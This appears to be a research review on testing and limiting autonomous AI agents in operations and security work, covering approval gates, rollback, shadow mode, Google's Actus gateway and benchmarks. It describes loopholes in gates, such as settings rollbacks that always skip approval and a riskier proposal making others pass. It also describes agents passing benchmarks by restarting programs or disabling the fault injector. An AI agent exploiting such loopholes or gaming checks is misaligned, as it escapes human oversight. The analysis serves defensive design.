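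Just telling a model how bad mistakes were didn't always help. When the researchers said that a wrong decision was four times as bad as asking, one small model's share of correct choices between acting and asking rose only from 62% to 64%. It reached 79% when the model could also reason at length. Further training on worked examples raised it to almost 100%, even on a type of decision the model hadn't practised. But when the accuracy figure wasn't given, the share fell to about 84%, because the model made one up.

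The models in this study are older than the best ones available now, and none of the decisions involved live systems. Still, the results suggest that a model can learn to apply a threshold correctly but needs a reliable *p* from another source. For a narrow task, that source can be the record of past cases.

### Testing both ideas on a broken system

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested narrowness and reversibility together in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* They introduced five faults into a demonstration social network made up of many small services, with 100 trials of each fault. The faults were an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, a wrong setting and an unreliable network link.

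The researchers who built GuardedAct compared it with three other ways of repairing a system. In direct execution, a language model of about GPT-4's ability wrote a repair and ran it immediately. A set of fixed rules applied one standard repair to each type of fault. In a narrower version of direct execution, the same model could choose only from five actions: restarting a service, draining it, shifting traffic, limiting the rate of requests and rolling back settings. GuardedAct offers the model the same five actions, simulates each proposal on a simplified copy of the network and sends the riskier ones to a person.

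| | Direct execution | Fixed rules | Five actions only | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage (healthy services that got worse after the repair) | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Success rate when rolling back a failed repair | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Average time to recovery | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
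| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

Limiting the model to five actions accounts for more than half of the improvement. This limit raised recovery by 14 of the eventual 23.4 points and cut collateral damage by 11.4 of the eventual 20.4 points, before any simulation or approval. This may be partly because a model that picks from a list can't write a faulty command.

The rest of the improvement is harder to attribute, because people handled 35% of the actions. On average, GuardedAct took 8.8 seconds longer to restore service than the version with five actions and no simulation. The simulation takes 8.2 seconds, which leaves almost no time for anyone to read a proposal and approve it. The results therefore seem to depend on an engineer who answers at once. Recovery would be slower on a real night shift. The low collateral damage is also partly due to that engineer.

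### A gate that one action always passes

GuardedAct decides which actions need approval by combining blast radius with reversibility. To estimate the blast radius *B*, it looks at every service within three links of the one it wants to change. For each, it multiplies the service's traffic by the fraction of the simulated time in which the service runs badly, and it adds up the results. It then calculates what Cai and colleagues call rollback confidence:

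1 − (*B* ÷ *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

Here *B*max is the largest blast radius among the actions the model proposed for the same incident, and *r* is a score from 0 to 1 for how easily someone can undo that type of action. The researchers set these scores using 30 recoveries they had labelled by hand. If the result is at least 0.6, GuardedAct carries out the action without approval. The last column of the table is calculated from the formula.

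| Action | Reversibility score *r* | Runs without approval if *B* is |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back settings | 0.90 | Any size |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | At most 73% of *B*max |
| Shift traffic | 0.30 | At most 57% of *B*max |
| Drain a service | 0.20 | At most 50% of *B*max |
| Restart a service | 0.10 | At most 44% of *B*max |

*B* can't be larger than *B*max, so rollback confidence can't be lower than *r*. For a settings rollback, it is always at least 0.90. GuardedAct would therefore carry one out at any threshold in the recommended range of 0.55 to 0.70, even if the simulation predicted that every service would fail. The settings file that CrowdStrike released in July 2024 shows how much damage a settings change can do.

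Oddly, the gate also measures each action only against the other proposals for the same incident, so adding a riskier proposal makes the others look safer. If the model proposes only restarting one minor service, *B* equals *B*max, the result is 0.10, and an engineer has to approve the restart however harmless it is. If the model adds a second proposal with three times the blast radius, the result for the same restart rises to 0.70 and it goes ahead. A fixed limit on *B* would prevent this and also catch the dangerous settings rollback.

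A mistake can do little harm even when the action has a low reversibility score. Restarting has the lowest score of the five because nobody can take back a restart. But a service that loses nothing important when it restarts is usually running again soon afterwards, so *C* is small. The decision rule gives the same result whether the harm stops because someone undid the action or because it ended by itself.

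The formula also leaves out *p*. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong diagnosis can lead GuardedAct to act on the wrong service if the action looks harmless in the simulation.

### How well undo works in practice

GuardedAct rolled back 90% of its failed repairs in a laboratory. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, looked for evidence from real use. The study covers 50 systems for running AI agents: 26 for programming, 12 for agents that run for a long time, and 12 research prototypes. For each system, Hapuarachchi searched for public reports of people using any of eight recovery mechanisms, such as undoing changes, resuming from a saved point or reading the log to find out what went wrong.

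The search found 128 reports from real use, none of them about the research prototypes. Recovery was full in only 19, partial in 54 and unsuccessful in 45, and the outcome of the other ten is unclear. Rollback led to a full recovery in one of 15 reports, and resuming from a saved point did so in one of 27. Logs worked best, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because they helped people find and repair the fault themselves.

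These numbers probably make undo look worse than it is. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People write an issue when something breaks. Suppose an undo command works 99 times in 100 and people use it 10,000 times. If half of the 100 failures lead to an issue, but only one success in a thousand is mentioned, the public record contains 50 failures and about ten successes, so the command appears to work about one time in six.

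Hapuarachchi also recorded only one outcome for each mechanism in each system, so a rollback feature that has worked thousands of times counts the same as one that somebody tried once. Hapuarachchi warns against reading the counts as failure rates.

An undo command can remove more or less than what the agent did. A user of the programming agent Aider ran its undo command to remove a bad edit and also lost some of their own unsaved changes. In another tool, Kilo Code, the revert command removed the main agent's edits but left those of the helper agents it had started. Both commands worked as their designers intended, and an agent on a live system could make either mistake.

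None of the 38 systems in practical use can compensate for effects that an agent has already had on the outside world, for example by refunding a payment. Six of the research prototypes come with at least a described method for this, and three with an evaluated one. For now, people have to deal with the remaining harm. Release software may well handle ordinary rollbacks better than these tools do, particularly at companies like Amazon that routinely test their rollbacks.

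### How many actions are irreversible

These concerns would matter less if agents rarely took irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers the largest measurement so far. The company had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, the individual steps in which a model uses another program, from customers who build on its Claude models. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

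The figure is low partly because it is a share of single steps, not whole tasks. An agent may read 50 files before it sends one email, and each read counts as much as the email. If 0.8% of steps were irreversible and they were spread evenly, 55% of tasks with 100 steps would include at least one. They surely aren't spread evenly, so the true share of tasks is lower, but it could still be far above 0.8%.

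The sample is also weak evidence about security and operations, because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from tests. It also found that Claude often identified human involvement where there was none, so it treats its oversight figures as upper limits.

Claude judged only whether someone could reverse each step, not whether anyone would notice that it needed reversing. Mistakenly blocking an address would presumably count as reversible whether the block lasted ten minutes or thirty days.

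## How is an agent's reliability checked before it may act alone?

To use a rule such as "block the address if it is at least 5% likely to be hostile", a company must know how often its agent is right. Language models judge their own accuracy badly, so the company needs a record of cases, which it usually builds in four stages. The agent works on past incidents, then follows live ones without changing anything, then makes changes that an engineer has approved, and finally acts alone on one kind of case.

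### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, the agent receives the alerts, logs and release records that existed when an old incident began, and proposes an action. The company compares this with the action that turned out to be right. Datadog, which sells monitoring software and an agent that investigates failures, considers tests on real incidents the most reliable way to measure progress.

Testers can replay a year of past incidents to an agent overnight without harming anyone, but the test has to include cases where nothing was wrong. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) gives the example of 40 trial releases, 20 harmful and 20 healthy. An agent that rolls back 20 of them could have caught every harmful release or removed every healthy one, so its 50% rollback rate doesn't show whether it is reliable. Testers need to measure both the share of harmful releases the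 agent rolls back and the share of healthy ones it rolls back by mistake.

Old incident records can also contain the answer. If the notes include a message written an hour after the alert, such as "rolled back the two o'clock release, errors gone", the agent can read the answer instead of working it out. The tester therefore has to remove everything written after the alert.

A bigger limitation is that past records cover only the actions people took. If the engineers restarted the payment service but the agent would have rolled back a release, the records don't show what the rollback would have done.

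### How Google grades its agents

Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the most detailed public account of such testing. Google first has to establish what the right answer was, and the evidence is usually scattered across chat messages, incident notes and typed commands. A program called IRM-Analyzer uses AI to assemble this evidence into a timeline of what the engineers suspected, which tools they used and what they changed.

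Google then sorts its labels, the recorded right answers, into three grades:

- *bronze*, which software assigns by rules of thumb
- *silver*, which software also assigns, but which Google calibrates against gold labels and accepts only above a minimum quality
- *gold*, which human experts have verified

Gold labels take up experts' time, so Google collects many of them during normal work. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests which changes fixed it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. After a long outage, however, an engineer may accept a plausible but wrong suggestion, which then becomes a gold label.

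Errors in the labels can make an agent look worse or better than it is. Suppose an agent is right in 99% of cases and the bronze labels are right in 95%. If their errors are unrelated, the agent matches the labels only about 94% of the time, which understates its accuracy. Overstating its accuracy is more dangerous, and this can happen when the agent and the labelling software make the same mistakes. If both tend to name the latest release as the cause, their answers match even when both are wrong. Google therefore distinguishes observed precision from true precision. Its experts keep reviewing a varied sample of incidents, and Google uses their answers to correct for errors in the automatic labels.

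Every night, Google tests its agents on recent incidents. A language model compares each agent's reasoning, steps and tool use with a reference example. Fixed rules score the final action, including the exact program and version of any rollback, so a good explanation can't make up for a wrong action.

That seems the right way to divide the grading, because a language model acting as judge may share the agent's blind spots, particularly if both are built on the same model. Google addresses this risk in programming by requiring strict separation between the AI that writes code and the AI that writes the tests. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't describe a similar separation between AI Operator and its judge.

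Grading the reasoning is still worthwhile, because an agent that reaches the right answer for the wrong reason may get the next one wrong. *Incident-Arena* (2026) cites results from another test, Cloud-OpsBench, of 76% accuracy in finding the cause of a fault but only 38% on a measure of whether the evidence supports the diagnosis.

Google requires "sustained, statistically significant success rates" against gold labels before it lets an agent act without approval. When AI Operator fails, the judge writes a critique and files a bug report with a plan to improve the agent.

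Google doesn't publish those success rates. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report AI Operator's precision or recall, the error rate for actions it takes alone, the size of the gold dataset or the threshold for promotion. Outsiders can assess the method, which looks careful, but they can't tell how well the agent performs under it.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, an agent receives live data but only records what it would have done. Microsoft similarly runs new Defender detectors in an audit mode.

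Live data is harder to work with than old incidents because logs arrive late, alerts contradict each other, and nobody yet knows the right answer. Shadow mode therefore reveals practical problems, such as a log the agent has no permission to read. It also shows whether the agent is fast enough. Identifying a bad release after 20 minutes doesn't help if the engineer on duty rolled it back after five.

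A team can often check whether the agent was right to propose a block by looking at what happened when the traffic was allowed. Suppose the agent would have blocked an address, but the online shop let the traffic through, and five minutes later a regular customer logged in from that address and bought shoes. The block would have been a false positive, at least for that customer. The team learns less if an existing rule had already blocked the address, because the customer then never appears in the logs.

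Rollbacks are harder to judge. If the agent and the engineer choose the same rollback, the shop soon sees whether it works. If the engineer restarts the payment service instead and the errors stop, nobody knows whether the agent's rollback would have stopped them too. Engineers can also be wrong. In one of the Gandalf cases, they overrode a correct warning about their own release. So someone has to review each disagreement.

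Shadow mode can't show the effects of an agent's actions, because the actions aren't carried out. An attacker whose address is blocked may switch to another, and a rollback may leave orders that the old version can't read. If an agent tries a second fix when the first one fails, shadow mode can fairly test only the first step of each case, because the first fix is never applied.

### From approval to acting alone

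Once the agent starts carrying out proposals that engineers have approved, the company can see whether the actions work and whether they can be undone. But engineers reject the proposals that look wrong, so the company still learns little about how much harm those would have done or how soon anyone would have noticed it.

The approval rate depends on the reviewers as well as the agent. Suppose the agent makes 500 proposals, ten of which are wrong, and the reviewers catch six. The recorded error rate is then 1.2% when the true rate is 2%, and four wrong actions have gone ahead. A team can check its reviewers by occasionally inserting proposals it knows to be wrong, with the actions disabled, and counting how many the reviewers reject.

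In the last stage, the agent may handle one kind of case alone. For the online shop, it could roll back the newest release of the website if the error rate doubles within half an hour. A good record on these rollbacks is very weak evidence that the agent can restart databases reliably, so that task would need its own record.

This stage can reveal mistakes that were too rare to appear earlier. But a person no longer judges each action, so the company has to keep checking a sample afterwards. Otherwise it will count a mistaken block as a success if nobody complains.

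### Promotion and demotion on a cloud network

Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a system that has gone through similar stages. Malik works for Microsoft Azure Networking and says it is deployed at "a major cloud provider", presumably Azure. The system repairs routers, switches, load balancers and firewalls. One agent classifies the incident, a second plans a repair, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks the result and reverses the repair if the check fails.

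The agents start by giving advice. Next they make changes with prior approval, then make changes that people review afterwards, and then work without people in approved categories. At a fifth level, they can also refine their own procedures. Reviewing changes afterwards is useful because the agent can act at full speed while a person still looks at each case.

Promotion depends on five measures:

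- the share of incidents the agent resolves correctly without help
- the average time to a verified repair
- the share of its actions that were unnecessary or incorrect
- how often the system has to reverse a repair
- how often people override the agent

An agent has to meet the threshold on all five measures for a minimum period. Two of them need careful interpretation. Few reversals may mean that the repairs are good or that the final check misses bad ones, and few overrides may mean that nobody is checking the agent's decisions.

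A circuit breaker automatically lowers the agent's autonomy in a category if failures there exceed a limit within a set time. If failures jump across all categories, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. The agent therefore loses trust faster than it gains it, which seems right for software that changes a live network.

Malik reports that, in categories engineers understand well, the system resolves over 90% of incidents without human help. Repairs that used to take hours now take minutes. The agents acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of those actions visibly affected customers.

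These results are good but hard to interpret, because Malik doesn't report the number of incidents, the promotion thresholds, or the share of all incidents that fall into the well-understood categories. If that share were half, the agents would resolve about 45% of all incidents. The 5% figure also covers only needless actions. It excludes cases where an agent found a real fault but applied the wrong fix, although the promotion criteria count both kinds of error. All of the evidence comes from an employee of the operator, and outsiders can't check it.

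### How many clean cases are enough?

How reassuring it is that no customer noticed a mistake depends on how many actions the agents took.

Suppose an agent has a true error rate of *e*, and its cases are independent. The chance that it gets *n* cases right in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *e* gives

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If an agent handles *n* cases without a mistake, a company can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. An agent with a higher error rate would get through all *n* cases without a mistake less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. An agent that has made 30 blocks, all correct, could still have an error rate of almost 10%.

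Even one or two mistakes raise the number of cases considerably:

| Mistakes in the test | Cases needed to show an error rate below 1% | Cases needed to show an error rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

The team has to fix the number of cases beforehand. If it instead waits for the first run of 300 cases without an error, even a poor agent will eventually pass by luck. Netflix's developers had the same problem when they kept looking at the results of a canary release.

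Precision is measured only on the cases in which the agent acts. If an agent looked at 300 alerts and blocked an address in 40 of them, its precision is based on those 40 cases. The two-to-four-week trial that Microsoft recommends for its Azure SRE Agent may be too short. At ten proposals a week, four weeks without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below about 7%.

Whether that is good enough depends on the action. In the earlier example, where a mistaken block lasts 30 days, the agent's precision must be above 96%, which takes about 75 cases without an error to demonstrate. If the same block lasts only ten minutes, hardly any test cases are needed, because the block is worth making even if the agent is usually wrong. Shorter expiry times therefore also reduce the amount of testing needed.

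Some actions are too rare to test this way. If the shop makes five releases a day and one in 50 is bad, it needs about 36 rollbacks a year, so collecting 300 would take more than eight years. Replaying old incidents or releasing faulty versions on a test system can fill part of the gap. Dividing the work into narrow categories makes the shortage worse. If 3,000 clean cases are spread evenly over 20 categories, each has 150, which is only enough to show an error rate below 2%.

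### Cases that resemble each other

A security team may record 300 blocked addresses in a single day, but these are unlikely to be independent tests of its agent. If one attacker guesses passwords from 300 rented machines with the same program, an agent that recognises the first machine will probably recognise the rest, so the team has learned only that its agent can handle that one attack.

Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If the cases come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), then *n* cases are worth about

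*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. Suppose the 300 blocks come from 30 attacks with ten addresses each, and *ρ* is 0.5. They are then worth about 55 independent cases, and a clean record shows an error rate below about 5.5% instead of 1%. If *ρ* is 1, they are worth only 30.

Mistakes also come in groups, which an average error rate doesn't show. An agent that misreads the traffic of one of a company's 20 branch offices will probably misread the traffic of the other 19, and may block all 20 in the same minute.

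### New versions

An agent's clean record does not carry over when the company replaces its language model, because the new model may handle most cases better but fail on some that the old one got right. The count *n* in the 3 ÷ *n* rule then restarts at zero, at least for cases the new agent has never seen.

The software around the model also affects how many faults an agent repairs. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, inside two different agents. On a system with realistic background disturbances, one agent repaired 61% of the faults and the other 76%.

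The old record still has some value, because the company can replay its 300 cases with the new version overnight and have engineers examine every case where the answer has changed. But if developers used those cases to improve the agent, a perfect score on them is weak evidence that it is reliable. Google's method partly avoids this problem by testing on recent incidents, though the agent also keeps changing in response to automatic bug reports. A cautious company would put each major new version back into shadow mode or behind an approval step until that version had its own record.

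The system an agent looks after changes even if the agent doesn't. The shop may move its payments to a new provider or rewrite its website, and some of the old cases then no longer match how the shop works.

### What public benchmarks test

A company without a record of its own may look at public benchmarks, which give different agents the same problems. Three cover operations: Microsoft's AIOpsLab, IBM's ITBench, and SREGym by Clark and colleagues. Microsoft publishes AIOpsLab scores on its *Leaderboard*, and *ITBench-AA* (2026), by Artificial Analysis and IBM, introduced a newer version of ITBench for comparing models. *ExCyTIn-Bench* by Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) and *CyberSOCEval* by Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) cover security.

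The table gives the highest score for each. The ITBench-AA score is from Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page in late November 2026.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Detect, locate, explain and repair faults | 79% on average, 67% on repairs (an agent using GPT-4) |
| ITBench-AA | Name the causes of a fault from saved records | 56% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
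| SREGym | Explain and repair faults in a running system | 61% for both together, 79% for repairs alone |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | Answer questions about an attack by searching logs | 0.606 out of 1 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| CyberSOCEval | Answer multiple-choice questions | 34% on malware, 53% on threat reports |

Most of these scores come from models that newer ones have overtaken. AIOpsLab's are largely from the GPT-4 era, and CyberSOCEval's predate GPT-5. *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports a more recent malware score of 29.7% on 478 questions, but it tested a security company's largest model, which is a specialist model and not one of the strongest available. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best agents could do in December 2026.

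### How the operations benchmarks differ from real delegation

SREGym comes closest to the work of an operations agent. It runs small copies of real cloud software, such as a hotel booking site, and introduces one of 90 problems, from wrong settings to failing disks. The agent submits a diagnosis, then tries to repair the system. A language model grades the diagnosis with a nine-question checklist, and its verdicts matched a human expert's in 95 of 100 sampled cases. A program checks whether the fault is gone and whether users' requests succeed again.

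Clark and colleagues also added noise, meaning minor disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself. Every agent then diagnosed the fault correctly less often. The agents tended to treat the first plausible oddity as the cause, and some found evidence of the real fault but discarded it because it didn't fit. Clark and colleagues conclude that repairs held up better than diagnoses, which is true of three of the four combinations of agent and model they tested. The fourth had the best repair score without noise, but its score fell from 79% to 61% when noise was added.

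Unfamiliar faults were harder still. Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 61% of 34 problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench when there was no noise, but only 28% of 13 problems with new kinds of fault. One of these new faults was a disk that intermittently failed to return data. In the runs that Clark and colleagues examined, the agents blamed the application without checking the disk.

When agents misdiagnosed a fault, they still repaired it in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent and the noise. Sometimes the agent recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy, and sometimes it kept trying until something worked. One agent needed an average of 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. On the shop's live website, most of those attempts would have been mistaken changes. The benchmark scores only the final state, so a repair score of 79% does not mean that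 79% of the agent's changes were correct.

Older benchmarks can accept even weaker repairs. According to *Incident-Arena*, AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is up afterwards. Clark and colleagues found that a script can pass eight of ITBench's 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting programs, which clears the alert without removing the fault. In both benchmarks, an agent can also find the program that injects the fault and switch it off, which is impossible in a real outage.

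ITBench-AA avoids these shortcuts because the agent only reads saved records of 59 incidents and lists the causes of each, without repairing anything. An attempt that misses any cause scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of the agent's list that is correct, so naming one real cause and one program that wasn't a cause scores 50%. Long investigations didn't necessarily help. In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took an average of 83 steps and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 and scored 46%.

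Average scores can also overstate how often an agent finishes the job, because they may include partial credit. In *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computing infrastructure, Claude Fable 5 had the best average, 89%, but it completed only 28 of 36 attempts (78%) perfectly. The second figure matters more when an agent acts alone. The 36 attempts were three tries at each of 12 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 36 independent trials would.

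Finding an arbitrary fault in an unfamiliar system, as SREGym requires, is harder than deciding whether to roll back the latest release, so an agent that scores 60% may still be excellent at rollbacks. But every SREGym problem contains a real fault, so an agent can't lose points by rolling back a healthy release. That is the mistake a company most needs to know about before it lets an agent act without approval.

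### Security benchmarks stop before the block

ExCyTIn-Bench tests how well an agent investigates a security alert. Wu and colleagues simulated eight attacks on a fictional company, including a ransomware attack and a fraud that used stolen email accounts. The agent starts from one alert and searches 57 tables of logs for a fact, such as which account the attacker used next. It receives full marks for the right answer and partial credit for an answer that includes an earlier step in the investigation. An agent that isolates laptops needs this skill, but it must also decide whether the evidence justifies disconnecting someone, which the benchmark doesn't test.

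CyberSOCEval is further from the delegated tasks. Deason and colleagues, from Meta and CrowdStrike, gave models a record of what a malicious program did on a test computer, or a report about a group of attackers, and asked questions with up to ten possible answers. More than one answer can be right, and a model gets credit only if it picks every right answer and no wrong ones. Guessing would earn under 1% on the malware questions, so 34% is well above chance. Deason and colleagues acknowledge that the format doesn't test deciding when to act, and that readers shouldn't treat the scores as predictions of accuracy in a real company. They hope to add a test of incident response later.

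They also expect organisations to want test sets built from their own data. A test set for automatic blocks would have to include the harmless addresses that look most hostile: those of the branch office with an outdated password, the hired security scanner, and the mobile gateway with 2,000 customers behind it.

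## What keeps a wrong decision small once the agent is acting?

An agent that has handled 300 cases without a mistake may still be wrong once in a hundred, so a company that lets it act needs to limit the harm from mistakes that testing missed. Some limits stop a bad action before it starts, and others interrupt or reverse it. A company can also have a person approve each action, but reviewers catch fewer mistakes than one might expect.

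### A request passes through Google's gateway

Google's AI Operator can't change live systems directly. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that it sends each request to a separate program called Actus, which decides whether to carry it out.

Suppose a website runs in four cells (groups of machines), each using 60% of its capacity, and one cell starts returning errors. AI Operator suspects a fault in that cell and wants to drain it, which would send its traffic to the other three. The request goes through roughly these steps:

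1. Actus gives the agent a list of permitted tools, for example for draining traffic or adding capacity. The agent picks one and can't run a script of its own.
2. Actus fills in the details and turns the request into an exact plan.
3. It does a dry run, which predicts the result without changing anything. The other three cells would rise from 60% to 80% of their capacity, so they can take the traffic.
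4. It checks that the drain addresses an open incident and that no other action in progress conflicts with it.
5. If the risk score is high or the system is in an unusual state, Actus lowers the autonomy level from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer to approve the drain.
6. Otherwise it drains the cell, then keeps checking whether the operation succeeded.

At the busiest hour, with every cell at 80%, the same drain would push the other three to 107%, which the dry run should show. The conflict check matters if a second agent is already draining another cell, because two drains that are harmless separately would together leave two cells at 120%. The incident check stops an agent from repairing a working system because it misread a log.

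None of these steps tests the diagnosis. If the errors come from a database that all four cells share, the drain is safe but useless, and Actus will probably allow it. AI Operator then detects that the alert is still active and investigates again. The mistake wastes a few minutes and some spare capacity, which seems acceptable. A dry run also checks conditions at only one moment, so a cautiously designed gateway would leave some margin in case traffic rises before the drain finishes.

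Actus also has an emergency stop, which Google calls the "Red Button". Engineers can use it to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission from all agents at once. Withdrawing L3 is probably the most useful in a large outage, because the agents can still investigate and propose fixes while people make the decisions.

Google hasn't published how Actus calculates the risk score or how often it refuses or downgrades a request.

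### Why the checks are fixed code

Papapanagiotou and colleagues sometimes call Actus an "agent", but its safety checks are deterministic, so the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. There are several reasons not to rely on a second language model to judge whether the drain looks safe, as Google could have done.

Ordinary code can reliably calculate whether three cells can carry the traffic of four, whereas a second model may miss the same problems as the first. An attacker who can write to the logs might add a line claiming that the security team has approved the drain, which could persuade a model but wouldn't change the cells' capacity.

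Fixed checks are also easier to test. Engineers can try the cases they care about, and the results hold until someone edits the code, whereas a new model version needs new tests. Google can therefore replace the model inside AI Operator without loosening the limits on what the agent can do.

Google applies the same checks to requests from people, on the principle that no single tool should be able to take down its live systems, whoever uses it. The gateway therefore also protects against engineers' typing errors.

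Fixed checks catch only mistakes that somebody foresaw. A capacity check won't detect that a drain would interrupt a customer's one-off data transfer, but a model with access to the customer's support ticket might. It could make sense to add a model that can object to an action but can't overrule the fixed checks.

### Which mistakes each limit contains

Google surrounds its agents with several other limits. Each helps against a different kind of error.

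| Limit | What it contains | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | An agent acting with an engineer's full access | Misuse of the agent's own access |
| Least privilege | The wrong kind of action, such as deleting a database | A wrong block by an agent that may block addresses |
| Rate limit | The same mistake repeated many times within minutes | One mistake that affects many people |
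| Circuit breaker | A series of failures that would otherwise continue | Mistakes that nobody notices |
| Emergency stop | Any harmful activity that an engineer notices in time | Harm already done |

Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that if a developer runs an agent under their own login, one bad prompt could bring down systems that serve users worldwide. If the agent has its own identity, the logs show whether a person or an agent made a change, and the company can withdraw the agent's access without locking out the developer. Google also uses separate identities to reserve some actions for people.

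Least privilege means the agent gets only the permissions its task requires. Google grants them on demand, so an agent with no incident to work on shouldn't have standing permission to change live systems.

A rate limit is harder to set. Suppose an agent mistakes the gateways of a company's 20 branch offices for attackers. With a limit of three blocks every ten minutes, 17 offices still have access when the first complaints reach the help desk. But under the same limit, the agent would need almost 17 hours to block 300 machines that are guessing passwords. Limiting the number of people affected would work better, because a rented server probably has no legitimate users, while an office gateway may have hundreds.

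Circuit breakers mainly protect against loops. An agent might restart a slow service, see errors caused by the restart, and restart it again. A breaker that trips after two failed attempts would hand the problem to an engineer. The network-repair system that Malik describes uses a breaker to lower its agents' autonomy. But a breaker needs some sign of failure, and mistakenly blocking an address may not produce one.

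An emergency stop depends on someone noticing the problem, and it doesn't repair anything. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* lists kill switches together with rollback, so that an agency can restore the last known safe state. Rollback matters because stopping an agent halfway through a repair can be worse than letting it finish. If the agent has just shut down a service to correct its settings, the service stays down until someone starts it again.

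### Undoing any repair that makes things worse

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that builds this kind of undo into every repair. Its language-model agents detect a fault in a cloud service, diagnose it and try to fix it. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. Ordinary code controls which agent runs when, and a mechanical program handles the undo.

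STRATUS measures how bad the situation is with a weighted sum:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

Before each repair, STRATUS records the system's current state and its severity, which is infinite if the whole system is down. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS measures the severity again. If it has risen, STRATUS restores the recorded state, and the agent can try a different plan. It stops when the alert has cleared, users' requests succeed and all components are healthy, or after nine retries.

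In one example from Chen and colleagues, the agent shuts down a service, changes it and restarts it. The severity rises from 15 to 22 while the service is off, then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, the agent installs a faulty version and the severity rises to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change and the severity returns to 15.

The proof that severity can't end up above its starting value is short. Every repair either finishes at the same severity or lower, or STRATUS reverses it. By induction, this holds after any number of repairs. It rests on three assumptions:

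- only one agent changes the system at a time
- undo restores the earlier state exactly
- each repair has a limited number of commands

STRATUS satisfies the second assumption by saving the state of each item before changing it, then undoing changes in reverse order. Undoing changes is easier on a platform such as Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines. Engineers give Kubernetes a description of the system they want, and it adjusts the machines to match, so STRATUS only has to restore the old description. STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

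### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof covers only the states between repairs. Customers who arrive while the severity is 30 get a service twice as bad as before by STRATUS's measure, even if the undo works a minute later. With up to ten attempts, this can happen repeatedly.

The proof also assumes that nothing changes while the agents are only reading, but a fault can spread during that time on a live system. If the online shop's payment provider fails during a good repair, the severity rises and STRATUS may undo the repair. The severity also doesn't include damage that sets off no alert, such as orders that the restored version can't read. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some changes inside applications, and effects outside the system, need more than a simple undo.

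The single-writer assumption is probably the hardest to meet at a large company. STRATUS's lock keeps its own agents from working at the same time, but engineers and release software can still change the system during a repair. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that one task may involve files, a database, settings and an outside web service, each of which keeps versions in its own way or not at all. When several agents share these systems, undoing one agent's work must not undo another's.

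The proposed solution labels every change with the identifier of the task that made it. Software could then reverse only that task's changes, restoring saved versions where they exist and taking compensating actions where they don't. The proposal does not specify when software should undo a half-finished task and when it should let the agent repair the damage.

### How much undo helped

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They also removed parts of the system to see which mattered.

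| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 s |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 s |

Retrying alone let STRATUS solve only one more problem, because each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next attempt. When it could also undo failed repairs, it solved another six and took less time. The best competing agent using the same model solved six of the 13 problems.

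STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems on ITBench, but that result is much weaker because it relied on restarting programs in eight problems. Clark and colleagues also found this shortcut in the benchmark, and Chen and colleagues admit that it might not work on a real system. Chen and colleagues inspected the nine AIOpsLab repairs and found that each addressed the cause of the failure or the conditions that triggered it.

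Even the AIOpsLab results depend on a lot of trial and error. STRATUS retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems and at least five times on more than 30%. On the shop's website, each failed attempt could affect customers. Today's models would probably choose the right repair on the first attempt more often, so retries would add less to the success rate, but undo would still limit the damage when a repair failed.

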